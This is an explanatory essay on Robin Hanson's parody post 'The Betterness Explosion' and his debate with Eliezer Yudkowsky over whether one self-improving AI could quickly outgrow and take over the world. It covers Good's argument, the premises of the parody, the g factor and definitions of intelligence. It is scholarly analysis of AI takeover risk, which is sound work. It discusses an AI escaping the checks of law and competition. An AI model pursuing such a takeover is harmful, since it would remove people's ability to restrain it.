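# Robin Hanson's "Betterness Explosion": a parody argument against the intelligence explosion

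## The dispute the post belongs to

"The Betterness Explosion" is a short parody that the economist Robin Hanson published on his blog on 21 June 2011. In it, a person discovers a theory of how to make things better, applies it to himself and to the theory, and soon rules the world. Hanson argues that much the same reasoning underlies a familiar fear about artificial intelligence, that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could go from obscurity to world dominance within weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI writer who had done most to press that fear, had already debated it with Hanson at length on a blog they once shared. The two debated it again before a live audience eight days after the post appeared. Arjun Panickssery includes the post in *Our Future*, an online selection of Hanson's writings on the long-run future.

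### Good's argument

The idea that Hanson parodied goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned from the definition in three steps:

1. Suppose that people build a machine that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual work.
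2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than people can, the better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that it would "unquestionably" follow.

There is little to dispute about the first redesign, since a machine that is better than everyone at all intellectual work is also better at designing machines. The later redesigns are more open to dispute, because Good did not specify how much better each machine would be than the one before it, how long each redesign would take, or whether one laboratory or the whole world would do the work. Yudkowsky opened his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and closed it by presenting the subject as an open problem.

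Good also supposed that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design an ultraintelligent machine, and he gave most of his abstract to a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. The idea that a theoretical insight would come first and an explosion would follow has therefore been part of the argument from the start, and it is the part Hanson parodies.

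Yudkowsky gave his own version in the 2011 debate, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He said that an AI better than its makers at programming AI need not build a separate successor, because it can reprogram modules within itself. People with computer interfaces in their brains might also set off an intelligence explosion by designing the next generation of interfaces, but he expected the purest and fastest form to be an AI rewriting its own source code. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and each improvement increases its ability to make the next one.

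### Three claims under one name

People who talk about an intelligence explosion may mean any of three different claims. The first is that machines will some day be far more capable than people. The second is that progress will speed up worldwide as machines take over more of the work of invention. The third is that one small project will overtake everyone else combined within days, weeks or months. Writers on the subject call this local and fast version "foom".

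Hanson accepts that machines could become very capable. At the 2011 debate he said that he and Yudkowsky completely agreed that silicon, or something like it, would eventually hold more of the world's intelligence than biological brains. In a 2014 post, also in *Our Future*, he wrote that he had always found it plausible that machines would end up better than people at pretty much every mental task.

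Hanson also thinks faster growth is likely. He counts three times when the growth rate of the human economy, or of whatever came before it, jumped within a short time: the arrival of humans, the start of farming and the start of industry. He told the audience in 2011 that growth after such a jump was a hundred or more times faster than before. Another jump would fit the pattern. Yudkowsky, his opponent that evening, summarized him as seeing "pretty strong reason" to expect such a change across the economy in general.

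Hanson disputes Yudkowsky's prediction of foom. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, starts from a passage in which Yudkowsky expects a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and he expected the resulting system to quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. In Hanson's similar 2014 description of foom, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would build a single machine, which would start out so weak that one person with ordinary tools could usually beat it. Within weeks, say, the machine could easily take over the world.

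The betterness post distinguishes the three claims from this one before attacking it, and Hanson explained the logic more fully in 2017. He wrote that believing in foom takes more than believing that machines will be much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours. It also requires believing that a team that starts small can quickly become better at improving its system than the rest of the world, including rival AI teams, is at improving everything else. Hanson's objection can therefore hold even if AI is powerful or arrives early, and the betterness post does not argue that AI will never be important.

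The distinction matters a great deal in practice. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations are already smarter and more powerful than most individuals, and that law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. If AI grows up across the whole economy, he expects the same restraints to keep working. A system that outgrew the rest of the world combined might escape them all, and everyone's safety could then depend on its initial design. In 2017 he concluded that if foom is unlikely, work on AI risk today may be much less valuable. That conclusion also requires assuming that slower, more widely shared progress would pose no dangers that call for early work.

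Even on foom, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree only in degree. "There is a chance he's right", Hanson told the 2011 audience, adding that somebody ought to be working on that chance and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He also described a believable route to a sudden local lead, in which engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. An almost correct copy would be useless, so the last improvement would turn a design with no use into one that works as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could make a great many copies at once. Hanson thought that order of events relatively unlikely but did not rule it out.

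### Two bloggers

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University whose work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, dates back to 1988. He spent nine years as an AI researcher, until about 1994, before moving to economics. Both careers shaped his scepticism. As an economist, he thinks of innovation as many small improvements that leak from one firm to the next. His years in AI gave him what he calls the "old-timers" view, that progress needs many little innovations and that most big new ideas turn out to be old ones.

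Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The original name dated from 2000, when "singularity" had a narrower meaning, and by 2011 he was joking that "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" would have been clearer. His alternative describes the programme fairly well, because he expected an intelligence explosion to start from one project and wanted that project to build what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose final goals and behaviour are good for people.

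Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main contributors to *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make in their thinking and how to correct them, according to LessWrong's page on the blog. Yudkowsky left the blog to Hanson in 2009 and founded LessWrong, a community site. They were publicly disagreeing about AI by 31 May 2008, when Hanson wrote that it seemed "on its face rather unlikely" that a single computer would improve itself so fast that within a few months the fate of humanity depended on its friendliness. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) dates their subsequent exchange of posts to June through December 2008.

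Most of the dispute took place in the last two months of 2008. On 12 November, Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a business plan from a company named UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

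The next day Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed an astonished audience hypertext, video conferencing and interactive text. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson asked why the story should seem more reasonable with an AI in place of the tool company. Yudkowsky thought the rise of human brains was a better precedent than any company, and the two exchanged posts until the end of the year, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

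Hanson and Yudkowsky did not come to agree, which bothered them more than it would have bothered most people because both knew a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Roughly, it shows that rational agents who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion and knows that the other knows his. By that standard, two writers on bias should have agreed long before, and Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience that their disagreement was "really quite embarrassing".

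Hanson presented the UberTool analogy seriously, but in February 2010 he tried ridicule, with a post that asked whether the "City-ularity" was near. In it, some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a perfect one, sell the land for trillions and spend the proceeds on a war machine. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes such a theory exists. The betterness post followed sixteen months later. It has the same structure but replaces the city with the even vaguer idea of betterness.

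### June 2011

The live debate took place at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, on 29 June 2011. Some wiki pages give the date as 30 June, but the transcript is dated 29 June, and Hanson wrote on 3 July that the debate was "on Wednesday", which was the 29th. Yudkowsky introduced Hanson as the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion and said there was no obvious second.

The motion held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against it. Hanson argued that early industry gave Edinburgh an advantage but not control of the world, and that farming spread about equally by farmers taking over territory and by their neighbours copying them. In his view, only the first humans had displaced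 nearly all their rivals, because those rivals could copy or share so little. A voter could therefore expect superhuman machines and explosive growth and still side with Hanson, if they thought the gains would spread.

The audience voted twice:

| | For the motion (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 45 | 40 |
| After the debate | 32 | 33 |

Hanson won in the sense that his side lost seven votes and Yudkowsky's lost thirteen. The larger shift was to having no opinion, and the moderator called the count "highly unscientific". Hanson put "won" in quotation marks in *Debating Yudkowsky* and said that contrarians usually win such debates.

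Hanson had used the post's central comparison at the Jane Street debate, telling Yudkowsky that intelligence is like "betterness", and his written account of the debate links to the post. Otherwise the post is easy to miss, because it is not a chapter in the e-book that he and Yudkowsky published in 2013. That book includes the City-ularity post among the exchanges of 2008, and its postscript contains the debate transcript, Hanson's account, Kaj Sotala's summary of the whole dispute and Yudkowsky's technical report.

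### Reductio and parody

In a *reductio ad absurdum*, a critic assumes a claim, derives something absurd from it, and concludes that the claim is false. In a parody argument, a looser relative, the critic copies the form of someone else's argument, changes the subject matter, and reaches a conclusion that nobody accepts. If the copy is faithful, the form alone doesn't prove the conclusion, and the original argument needs further support.

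In the classic example, the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive, that a being which exists is greater than one which is merely imagined, and that God must therefore exist. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the most excellent island anyone can conceive. Nobody believes in the island because of that proof, so something must be wrong with reasoning of this kind, even if the critic cannot say exactly what.

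A successful parody takes away one reason for believing a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Gaunilo's did not show that there is no God, and he did not mean it to. The standard reply to a parody is to find a difference between the two cases and show that the original argument depends on it. Anselm's defenders have said that an island can always have one more palm tree, so "the most excellent island" refers to nothing, whereas perfect knowledge or perfect power has a natural upper limit. Someone defending the intelligence explosion against Hanson likewise has to find something that is true of intelligence but not of betterness, and show that the argument depends on it.

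## The betterness story and its argument, premise by premise

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, lists the betterness post among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The post is well under a thousand words long, and Hanson spends roughly the first third of it on the story. Billions of people, he begins, struggle year after year to make just a few things a bit better. Perhaps they achieve so little because nobody has found the right "grand unified theory of betterness". Then somebody discovers the basics of one:

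1. The discoverer applies the theory to himself and becomes healthier, richer, sexier, better organized and harder-working.
2. Being better makes him better at theorizing, so he improves the theory.
3. He goes round this loop several times, until he has a much better theory.
4. He turns to the world around him. He might start a business and get better at winning over investors, customers and employees, or he might simply make better investments. He could also win an election and govern his city or nation well, or defeat his opponents with a superior weapon, army or revolution.
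5. By one of these routes he soon owns, rules or conquers the world.

Hanson then parodies Yudkowsky's concern with Friendly AI by concluding that it seems very important for the first discoverer to be "a very nice generous person who will treat the rest of us well".

Hanson says this "might sound silly", but points out that some smart, well-meaning people worry about a very similar scenario. Their version replaces "betterness" with "intelligence", and whoever finds the theory uses it to build a self-improving machine.

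### The premises

Hanson does not number his claims, but his explanation of the joke comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is little reason to expect a useful grand theory of betterness, beyond what people already know.
2. "Intelligence", as people use the word in the feared scenario, means roughly mental betterness.
3. A thing becomes broadly smarter only if many separate abilities improve.
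4. Theories that improve many abilities at once are rare.
5. So anyone who fears that a theory of intelligence will let one machine take over the world needs separate evidence that such a theory exists.

The premises form two arguments. Premises 1 and 2 form an argument by analogy, which depends on how closely intelligence resembles betterness. Premises 3 and 4 are directly about abilities and theories, and Hanson could have stated them without the betterness story. A reader who finds the comparison unfair still has to answer this second argument.

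Hanson supports premise 1 by calling betterness "mostly a concept about us and what we want" and asking why it should correspond to anything about which people could make powerful discoveries. Chemists have a theory of acids because acids share a chemistry, but they have no theory of gifts, since a ring and a concert ticket are both gifts only because of what people do with them. Similarly, a better joke and a better army have little in common except that somebody prefers them.

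Hanson supports premise 2 by appealing to how people use the word "intelligent". They apply it to a person, a machine, a company or even a nation that has broad mental or computational abilities that matter for its tasks and goals. He concludes that an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities rather than one particular capability called intelligence. He admits that intelligence doesn't match betterness exactly, since the feared scenario concerns only mental betterness, but he adds that most of the betterness people care about is mental.

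People apply "intelligent" loosely to many capable things, but this is weak evidence about whether those things share a mechanism. People also called fires, summers and fevers hot long before anyone knew what heat was, and they were describing something with a single physical basis.

In premise 4, Hanson writes that theories which improve capabilities usually cover a narrow range, and that very general and useful ones are "quite rare". Yudkowsky had already named some candidates in the 2008 exchange. He defined an insight as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, and gave the example of calculus, which did this for physics. He also described science as a discovery about how to discover. These are real exceptions, and science has improved a great many human activities, but neither let its first discoverers take over the world. The fear of such a takeover therefore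 requires a theory that has broader effects and is harder for others to copy.

### Why one improvement is not enough

Premise 3 is easier to judge with numbers. The following example is an illustration and not Hanson's own. It uses Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 and which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

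Here f is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and n is how many times faster that part has become.

Suppose a job consists of twenty tasks that each take five hours, and a worker does them one after another. The whole job takes 100 hours. If the worker becomes ten times faster at one task, that task takes half an hour and the job takes 95.5 hours, so the worker finishes the job only about 5% faster. Even if that task took no time, the job would still take 95 hours. If the worker becomes ten times faster at all twenty tasks, the job takes ten hours.

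| Tasks made ten times faster | Hours for the whole job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 95.5 | 1.05 |
| 10 of 20 | 55 | 1.82 |
| 19 of 20 | 14.5 | 6.90 |
| 20 of 20 | 10 | 10 |

Neglecting a single task cuts the final gain from 10 to 6.9, because that task then takes up more than a third of the remaining time. The worker could reach the bottom row by improving the tasks one at a time, but that would take twenty separate tenfold advances. Hanson expects AI progress to consist of work like this, spread over many people and many years.

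He made a similar point about minds in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes by a funder investigating the risks of advanced AI. He thinks the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that one mental task may use several of them. The more modules a mind has, the less its overall performance is likely to rise when one of them improves. According to the notes, this is his main reason for doubting that a few more innovations would produce human-level AI. He compared modules to industries. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage within its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy.

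The same arithmetic shows that the premise fails when f, the share of the work that an improvement reaches, is large, which can happen even when there are many tasks. If the same search procedure takes up 80 percent of the time in each of the twenty tasks, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job about 3.6 times. A faster computer chip speeds up all the work at once. Hanson responded to such cases in a 2014 post, arguing that a feedback effect gives one project little advantage if it works nearly as well for everyone else, and rivals can usually buy the same chips. This defends his conclusion about a single project taking over, but not the claim that broad improvement is always slow.

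Open Philanthropy's staff suggested another way around the premise. They thought a few insights were more likely to let an AI learn to do many things very quickly than to improve all those abilities directly. The finished system might be as complicated as Hanson expects, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced that complexity. Many abilities would still have to improve, as premise 3 requires, but nobody would have to improve each one by hand. Hanson had rejected a similar idea in 2014, writing that a project much better at learning would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, so the disagreement is partly about whether learning is one ability or many.

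Another challenge accepts that abilities are separate. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, argues that an intelligence explosion requires only those that help increase intelligence. A machine doesn't need to tell better jokes to design a better machine. It could improve at a few tasks first, then use those improvements to acquire the other abilities.

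The challenge considerably weakens premise 3 as a point about the start of an explosion, but it does not remove the bottleneck. If designing AI consisted of only four equal tasks, a tenfold gain in one of them would still speed up the whole by a factor of only about 1.3. Hanson also thinks innovation is a broad activity, and he wrote in 2014 that a system able to innovate well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. *Don't Fear the Reaper* is also sceptical of a rapid explosion. It argues that narrowing the list lets researchers use statistics and computer science to judge how hard each task is to improve, instead of speculating about intelligence in general.

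### The drugged person

Hanson makes one clear exception for minds that are artificially hobbled, where removing the obstacle can improve many abilities at once. His example is a person so heavily drugged that they can hardly think. When the drug wears off, memory, speech and judgment may return together. Nobody has to discover a theory of memory or speech, because the person had those abilities all along.

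The drug slows every task, so f in Amdahl's law is 1. The sudden success that Hanson thought possible for brain scanning is similar, because the last correction would make a whole set of human abilities available at once.

Hanson limits the exception to "artificial restrictions", but a natural bottleneck could have the same effect. A machine might have many partly developed abilities that it can't use because one component is missing, and adding that component would improve them all. Hanson came close to granting this in 2017, when he wrote that a system might enter a range containing "a large natural threshold effect" and gain abilities out of proportion to its size. Observers know what a drugged person could do before taking the drug, but they have no such record for a new kind of machine, so they may not discover a bottleneck until someone removes it.

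### Tools and cities

The two earlier stories make some of the same points with less obviously silly subjects. In "Fund UberTool?", the 2008 post about a company with a set of self-improving tools, Hanson started from the ordinary fact that people use some types of tools to improve others. The improvement can run in a circle, with A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and C helping to improve A. Hanson accepted that such circles contribute to growth and that a set of tools can sometimes improve especially fast. But he wrote that these "storms of mutual improvement" usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

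Unlike the betterness story, UberTool concedes that improvement loops exist. Hanson doubts that one team could use such a loop to gain world power, and one reason is Engelbart's career. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

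In a reply reprinted with the post, Yudkowsky accepted that UberTool would need an extraordinary innovation. He said it would have to be on the order of the invention of animal or human brains, and that farming was too low a standard. He saw no reason why an innovation honestly assessed as much larger than farming should have a smaller impact. He would distrust UberTool if its founders talked about return on investment, because they would not be acting as if they believed their own plan.

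A few days later Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", the degree to which a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The lumpier the design, the more competitors will differ. The betterness argument amounts to a claim that minds are not lumpy. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

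*Is The City-ularity Near?* is closer to the betterness post, with a theory, a spiral of improvement and a conquest, but Hanson does more to make the prize look real. He cites an estimate that land in the New York area was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. He says the area had over 30 percent of the developed world's real estate value in 2002, but his figures give about 27 percent. The land is valuable mainly because of how people have organized activity on it, and nobody understands that organization at a deep level. Anyone who did could in principle repeat it on one of the 72,000 other areas of that size on Earth and make trillions of dollars.

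The enormous reward does not make the theory any more likely to exist. Developers have raised enough money to build whole new cities, such as New Songdo in South Korea, but they don't know how to make a city dramatically better. Hanson thinks that cities work well because people get a lot of details right, and that a redesign from scratch succeeds only if the designer already knows which changes are good.

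The city story also adds interdependence. In the Amdahl example, improving one task doesn't affect the other nineteen, but moving a city's railway line can ruin a shopping street. Hanson says the same of minds, whose parts "depend intricately on each other", and concludes that cities and minds both improve best by gradual steps. Yet interdependence can also help a designer. In Hanson's story, each improvement makes the city more attractive and so raises the gain from the next one. He mocks the resulting spiral, but the mechanism is sound, so he also needs to claim that designers cannot foresee enough of the interactions to exploit it.

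### Whether the parody is fair

The most persistent critic in the comments under the betterness post argued that Hanson had chosen an empty concept. A general theory of betterness would need a single mechanism that makes cups of tea, cars, planets and girlfriends better, so that strengthening it would improve them all. The critic said that no such mechanism exists and called the idea "just a string of words", but thought that mechanisms supporting all kinds of intelligent behaviour are conceivable and that someone might find a way to improve them. On this view, the absurdity of the betterness story is no evidence about intelligence.

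Hanson's answer survives as a quotation in the critic's next comment. He said that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is "pretty much" a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that "theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power". The critic complained that Hanson had merely used the empty concept again, and gave up on the discussion. Another reader wondered whether the critic was denying that progress exists.

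Some advice does make many things slightly better, so the answer is more moderate than the post's. For example, keeping records and trying one change at a time help a cook, a general and a comedian. If a "theory of betterness" means advice like this, the phrase has a meaning, and Hanson's claim that such theories add little power is plausible.

The critic is still right about the analogy. The betterness story is silly because betterness has no common mechanism, and Hanson would agree that it has none. The intelligence explosion is silly for the same reason only if intelligence also lacks a common mechanism. The story cannot establish this, because the critic disputed the resemblance between betterness and intelligence, and Hanson's answer restates that resemblance without new evidence. Premises 3 and 4 give him better support, and the critic's objection does not address them.

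This objection is weaker against the city-ularity. "City" is not an empty word, cities are physical things with causes that people can study, and a deep theory of them is at least conceivable. Yet most people don't expect such a theory to let its discoverer conquer the world. Hanson's general point is that a thing can be real, valuable and open to improvement without there being a powerful theory of it, and that point survives even if betterness was a poor choice of subject.

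Other commenters looked for a difference in the self-improvement loop itself. One wrote that if they could modify their own source code, and so re-engineer their own brain, the result would be a sort of betterness explosion. Another pointed out that an AI, unlike a human infant, would arrive in a culture that already understood in detail how to make AIs. Hanson's discoverer has to improve himself by ordinary means, whereas an AI could alter the program that does its thinking. This difference is real, though having access to a program is not enough to know which changes would improve it.

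### Refutation or burden of proof

Hanson ends by granting that the scenario is possible, but he wants "clearer indications that such a theory even exists" before anyone gives the fear much weight. His premises would not support a stronger conclusion, because a rare theory may still turn up, and one would be enough.

In November 2011, lukeprog collected objections on LessWrong in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, and a commenter called XiXiDu suggested adding the betterness and city-ularity posts. Another commenter, antigonus, drew the same distinction, proposing to separate criticisms that show an explosion to be unlikely from criticisms that only undermine the arguments for it. The second kind moves a person back towards whatever they believed before hearing those arguments.

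Most of the betterness post undermines Good's argument in this way. Suppose a reader gave a local explosion one chance in a hundred, then raised that to one in two after reading Good. If Hanson persuades this reader that Good's reasoning proves nothing by itself, the figure should fall back to about one in a hundred, not to zero. Premises 3 and 4 give positive reasons to expect slow, scattered progress, so they might lower it somewhat further, but only as far as the evidence supports them.

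The parody is enough to answer Good's certainty, because it shows that a loop of improvement can be easy to describe and still fail to happen. But Yudkowsky offered further evidence, including the evolution of the human brain, and Hanson can answer him only by examining that evidence.

People can also have good reason to act on a possibility they think is unlikely. In the UberTool post, Hanson conceded that the potential gains were so large that "even a very tiny probability" of success might tempt an investor. The same reasoning applies to losses. If a local explosion could endanger everyone, a small chance of one might justify some work on preventing it, even if nobody has met Hanson's burden of proof. Hanson accepted this at the Jane Street debate.

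Hanson's later case against spending heavily on AI risk rests on timing as well as probability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will know more about the problem later and that money spent now won't be available then, so spending it now requires a compelling reason, which he had not found in the existing arguments. Someone could accept the whole betterness argument and still disagree with him about spending if they thought a local explosion was unlikely but would leave no time to prepare.

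## Is intelligence one thing or many?

Yudkowsky came closest to replying to the betterness post in a few minutes of the Jane Street debate, when he and Hanson argued directly over premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is that "intelligence" means roughly mental betterness, and premise 3 is that a thing becomes broadly smarter only if many separate abilities improve.

### The exchange at Jane Street

In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, Hanson defined intelligence as "whatever mental capacities exist that allow us to do mental tasks". Under this definition, "intelligence" is a label for the whole bundle of capacities, so citing it doesn't explain why a mind does well. He later said he was "less enamored of the idea that there's this intelligence thing". He pointed out that about 70 percent of world income pays for creatures that think, but he considered it an open question how much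 of their usefulness comes from thinking well in general and how much from knowing many particular things. Employees are useful partly because they have learned a job from other people and from practice.

Yudkowsky first answered that a machine might learn much faster than people do. It could start out knowing little, because it could observe the world or download what people had already written. He then gave the example of the trading firm hosting them, which had found very smart people before teaching them the job. He guessed that the firm would fall in the rankings if it tried to teach the same job to people with IQs thirty points lower. He thought thirty points was a tiny difference compared with what a designer could achieve by changing the brain's machinery.

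Hanson compared intelligence to betterness and added that New York is a good city because of "thousands of little things" rather than any one thing. Yudkowsky preferred to compare intelligence to a car. A car moves forward because of its particular design as a machine, even though somebody could ask about its mysterious "forwardness".

This is a good answer to the parody, because "forwardness" is as vague as "betterness" but, like heat, has a mechanism behind it. But the comparison doesn't show that intelligence has such a mechanism, and even a car has many parts that must all work. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky described the mind as several major systems that do particular tasks and cooperate, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones. Hanson thought the mind had far more important parts.

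Yudkowsky also asked why one species came to dominate. If mental abilities were separate, he would have expected perhaps twenty species, each good at different things. Hanson agreed that something had changed with humans, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* he said it was the accumulation of insights through culture. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that chimpanzees could copy too little of it to catch up.

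Hanson's explanation accounts for a single winner without supposing that humans are better at thinking in general. But it also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, since the ability to accumulate culture eventually improved nearly everything people do, including chemistry and finance, which our ancestors did not evolve to do. Hanson has to treat this ability as a rare exception to his premises, as he did at the debate, where he asked how many more things like it remained.

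### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, explained this. Psychologists now commonly estimate g by principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among people as possible. This component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. General factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment and job performance.

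The pattern is therefore well established, but its cause is disputed. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of the scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes people to score well. Spearman thought the cause was something like "mental energy", and later researchers have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. Hanson made the same distinction at Jane Street. He said the factor shows how the abilities of actual people correlate, and it doesn't follow that anyone could build the factor into a machine.

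In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown how this could happen. Suppose, for example, that people have 100 mental abilities that vary independently, and that each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for about (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent, of the variance. That is as strong a general factor as psychologists find in people, but here it comes entirely from 100 separate abilities. Raising every score substantially would require improving a great many of them.

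Hanson offered three explanations of his own:

- People who are smart in one way tend to have children with people who are smart in another, so their children inherit both advantages. Biologists call this assortative mating.
- Abilities may be complementary, so that having one makes another more useful or easier to acquire. A child who reads well, for instance, can learn more mathematics from a book.
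- Brains may differ in the amount of some chemical resource that every mental task uses.

Only the third explanation requires a common mechanism. A person with more of the resource would do better at everything, and the dispute is over whether that kind of single cause exists. Hanson could still reply that a resource is not an insight into how to design a mind. He wrote that there is little reason to think people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that others lack.

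If he is right, an AI designer can learn very little from IQ, which is awkward for both men. Factor analysis measures only differences between people, so it cannot detect a mechanism that everyone has in nearly the same form. All people might share one excellent learning algorithm, and IQ tests would measure only how their copies vary. At the debate Yudkowsky called the g factor "pretty weak evidence", although he thought its defenders were making better experimental predictions than believers in multiple intelligences.

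### What a definition can settle

Another response to Hanson is to define intelligence precisely enough that the comparison with betterness no longer works. Yudkowsky defined it in 2008 as efficient cross-domain optimization, or optimization power divided by the resources used. An agent's optimization power is its ability to bring about outcomes that rank high among its preferences. It can be expressed in bits:

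optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

If only one outcome in 1,024 would have been as good, the agent has exerted 10 bits. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess program that can do nothing else, and "efficient" excludes an agent that succeeds only by using more resources. A machine that exerts 15 bits with 5 units of energy therefore counts as more intelligent than one that exerts 20 bits with 10 units, even though the second gets a better result. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's definition in a 2012 chapter that argued for taking an intelligence explosion seriously.

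The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a more formal measure, which they called universal intelligence. In words, it is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that cannot exceed 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments count for more, because each extra bit of length halves the weight.

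Both definitions give "more intelligent" a meaning, which answers the complaint that intelligence is an empty word, but neither shows that intelligence has one cause. Economists can define gross domestic product exactly and compare it between countries, yet it adds up millions of activities, and no single mechanism raises them all. Similarly, two agents could have the same universal intelligence because one does well in some environments and the other does well in the rest.

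Hutter's work does contain something closer to a grand theory. He described an ideal agent called AIXI, definable in a single line, that achieves the highest possible score on the measure. No computer can run it, because it would have to consider every possible program that might explain its observations. AIXI is a fully general theory of intelligence, and it has given its discoverer no great power, which is roughly what Hanson predicted of theories of betterness. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difficulty at Jane Street, where he described learning, or "Bayesian updating", as a "core trick" behind intelligence but said that nobody could compute it in full and that a real mind has to approximate it. A single approximation might work well almost everywhere, or a mind might need a different one for each kind of problem, and the definitions are compatible with both possibilities. Hutter (2012) later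 asked, in *Can intelligence explode?*, what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

In a published response to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson argued that their worry has little to do with how artificial or how intelligent our successors will be. To make the point, he replaced "machines" with "descendants" in a passage from the chapter. He said that capacity and values have both changed faster over time, so the members of each generation live to see more powerful successors with values they dislike. He called trying to prevent this by fixing the values of future AI "value totalitarianism", though he admitted it deserved consideration. Unlike the objection in the betterness post, this one does not attack the definition of intelligence, and it would apply just as well if intelligence turned out to be one thing.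 It also depends on AI systems resembling descendants, and the person who posted the response objected that nobody treats a computer virus as a child merely because people made it.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to do without the word altogether. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first restates Good's argument in terms of intelligence and then concedes that there may be no single thing of that name. He replaces it with two capacities, G and H, and three assumptions:

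1. Increases in G bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. H is a capacity that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces some small increase in H.

It follows that G will explode, and H with it, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities. Chalmers suggests programming ability as G and some particular kind of reasoning as H. If each generation of programs has 10 percent more G than the one before, a hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log 1.1 generations, or about 49. With 50 percent gains, it takes 12.

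This is a more exact version of the reply that an explosion needs only the abilities that help produce more ability. Premise 2 of the betterness argument is irrelevant here, because Chalmers never mentions intelligence in general. Premise 3 still matters, but it bears on two narrower questions. The first is whether programming is a bundle of many skills, as Hanson thinks innovation is. If so, G may not amplify itself as assumption 1 requires. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent and so on, which would leave G leveling off about 21 percent above its starting point.

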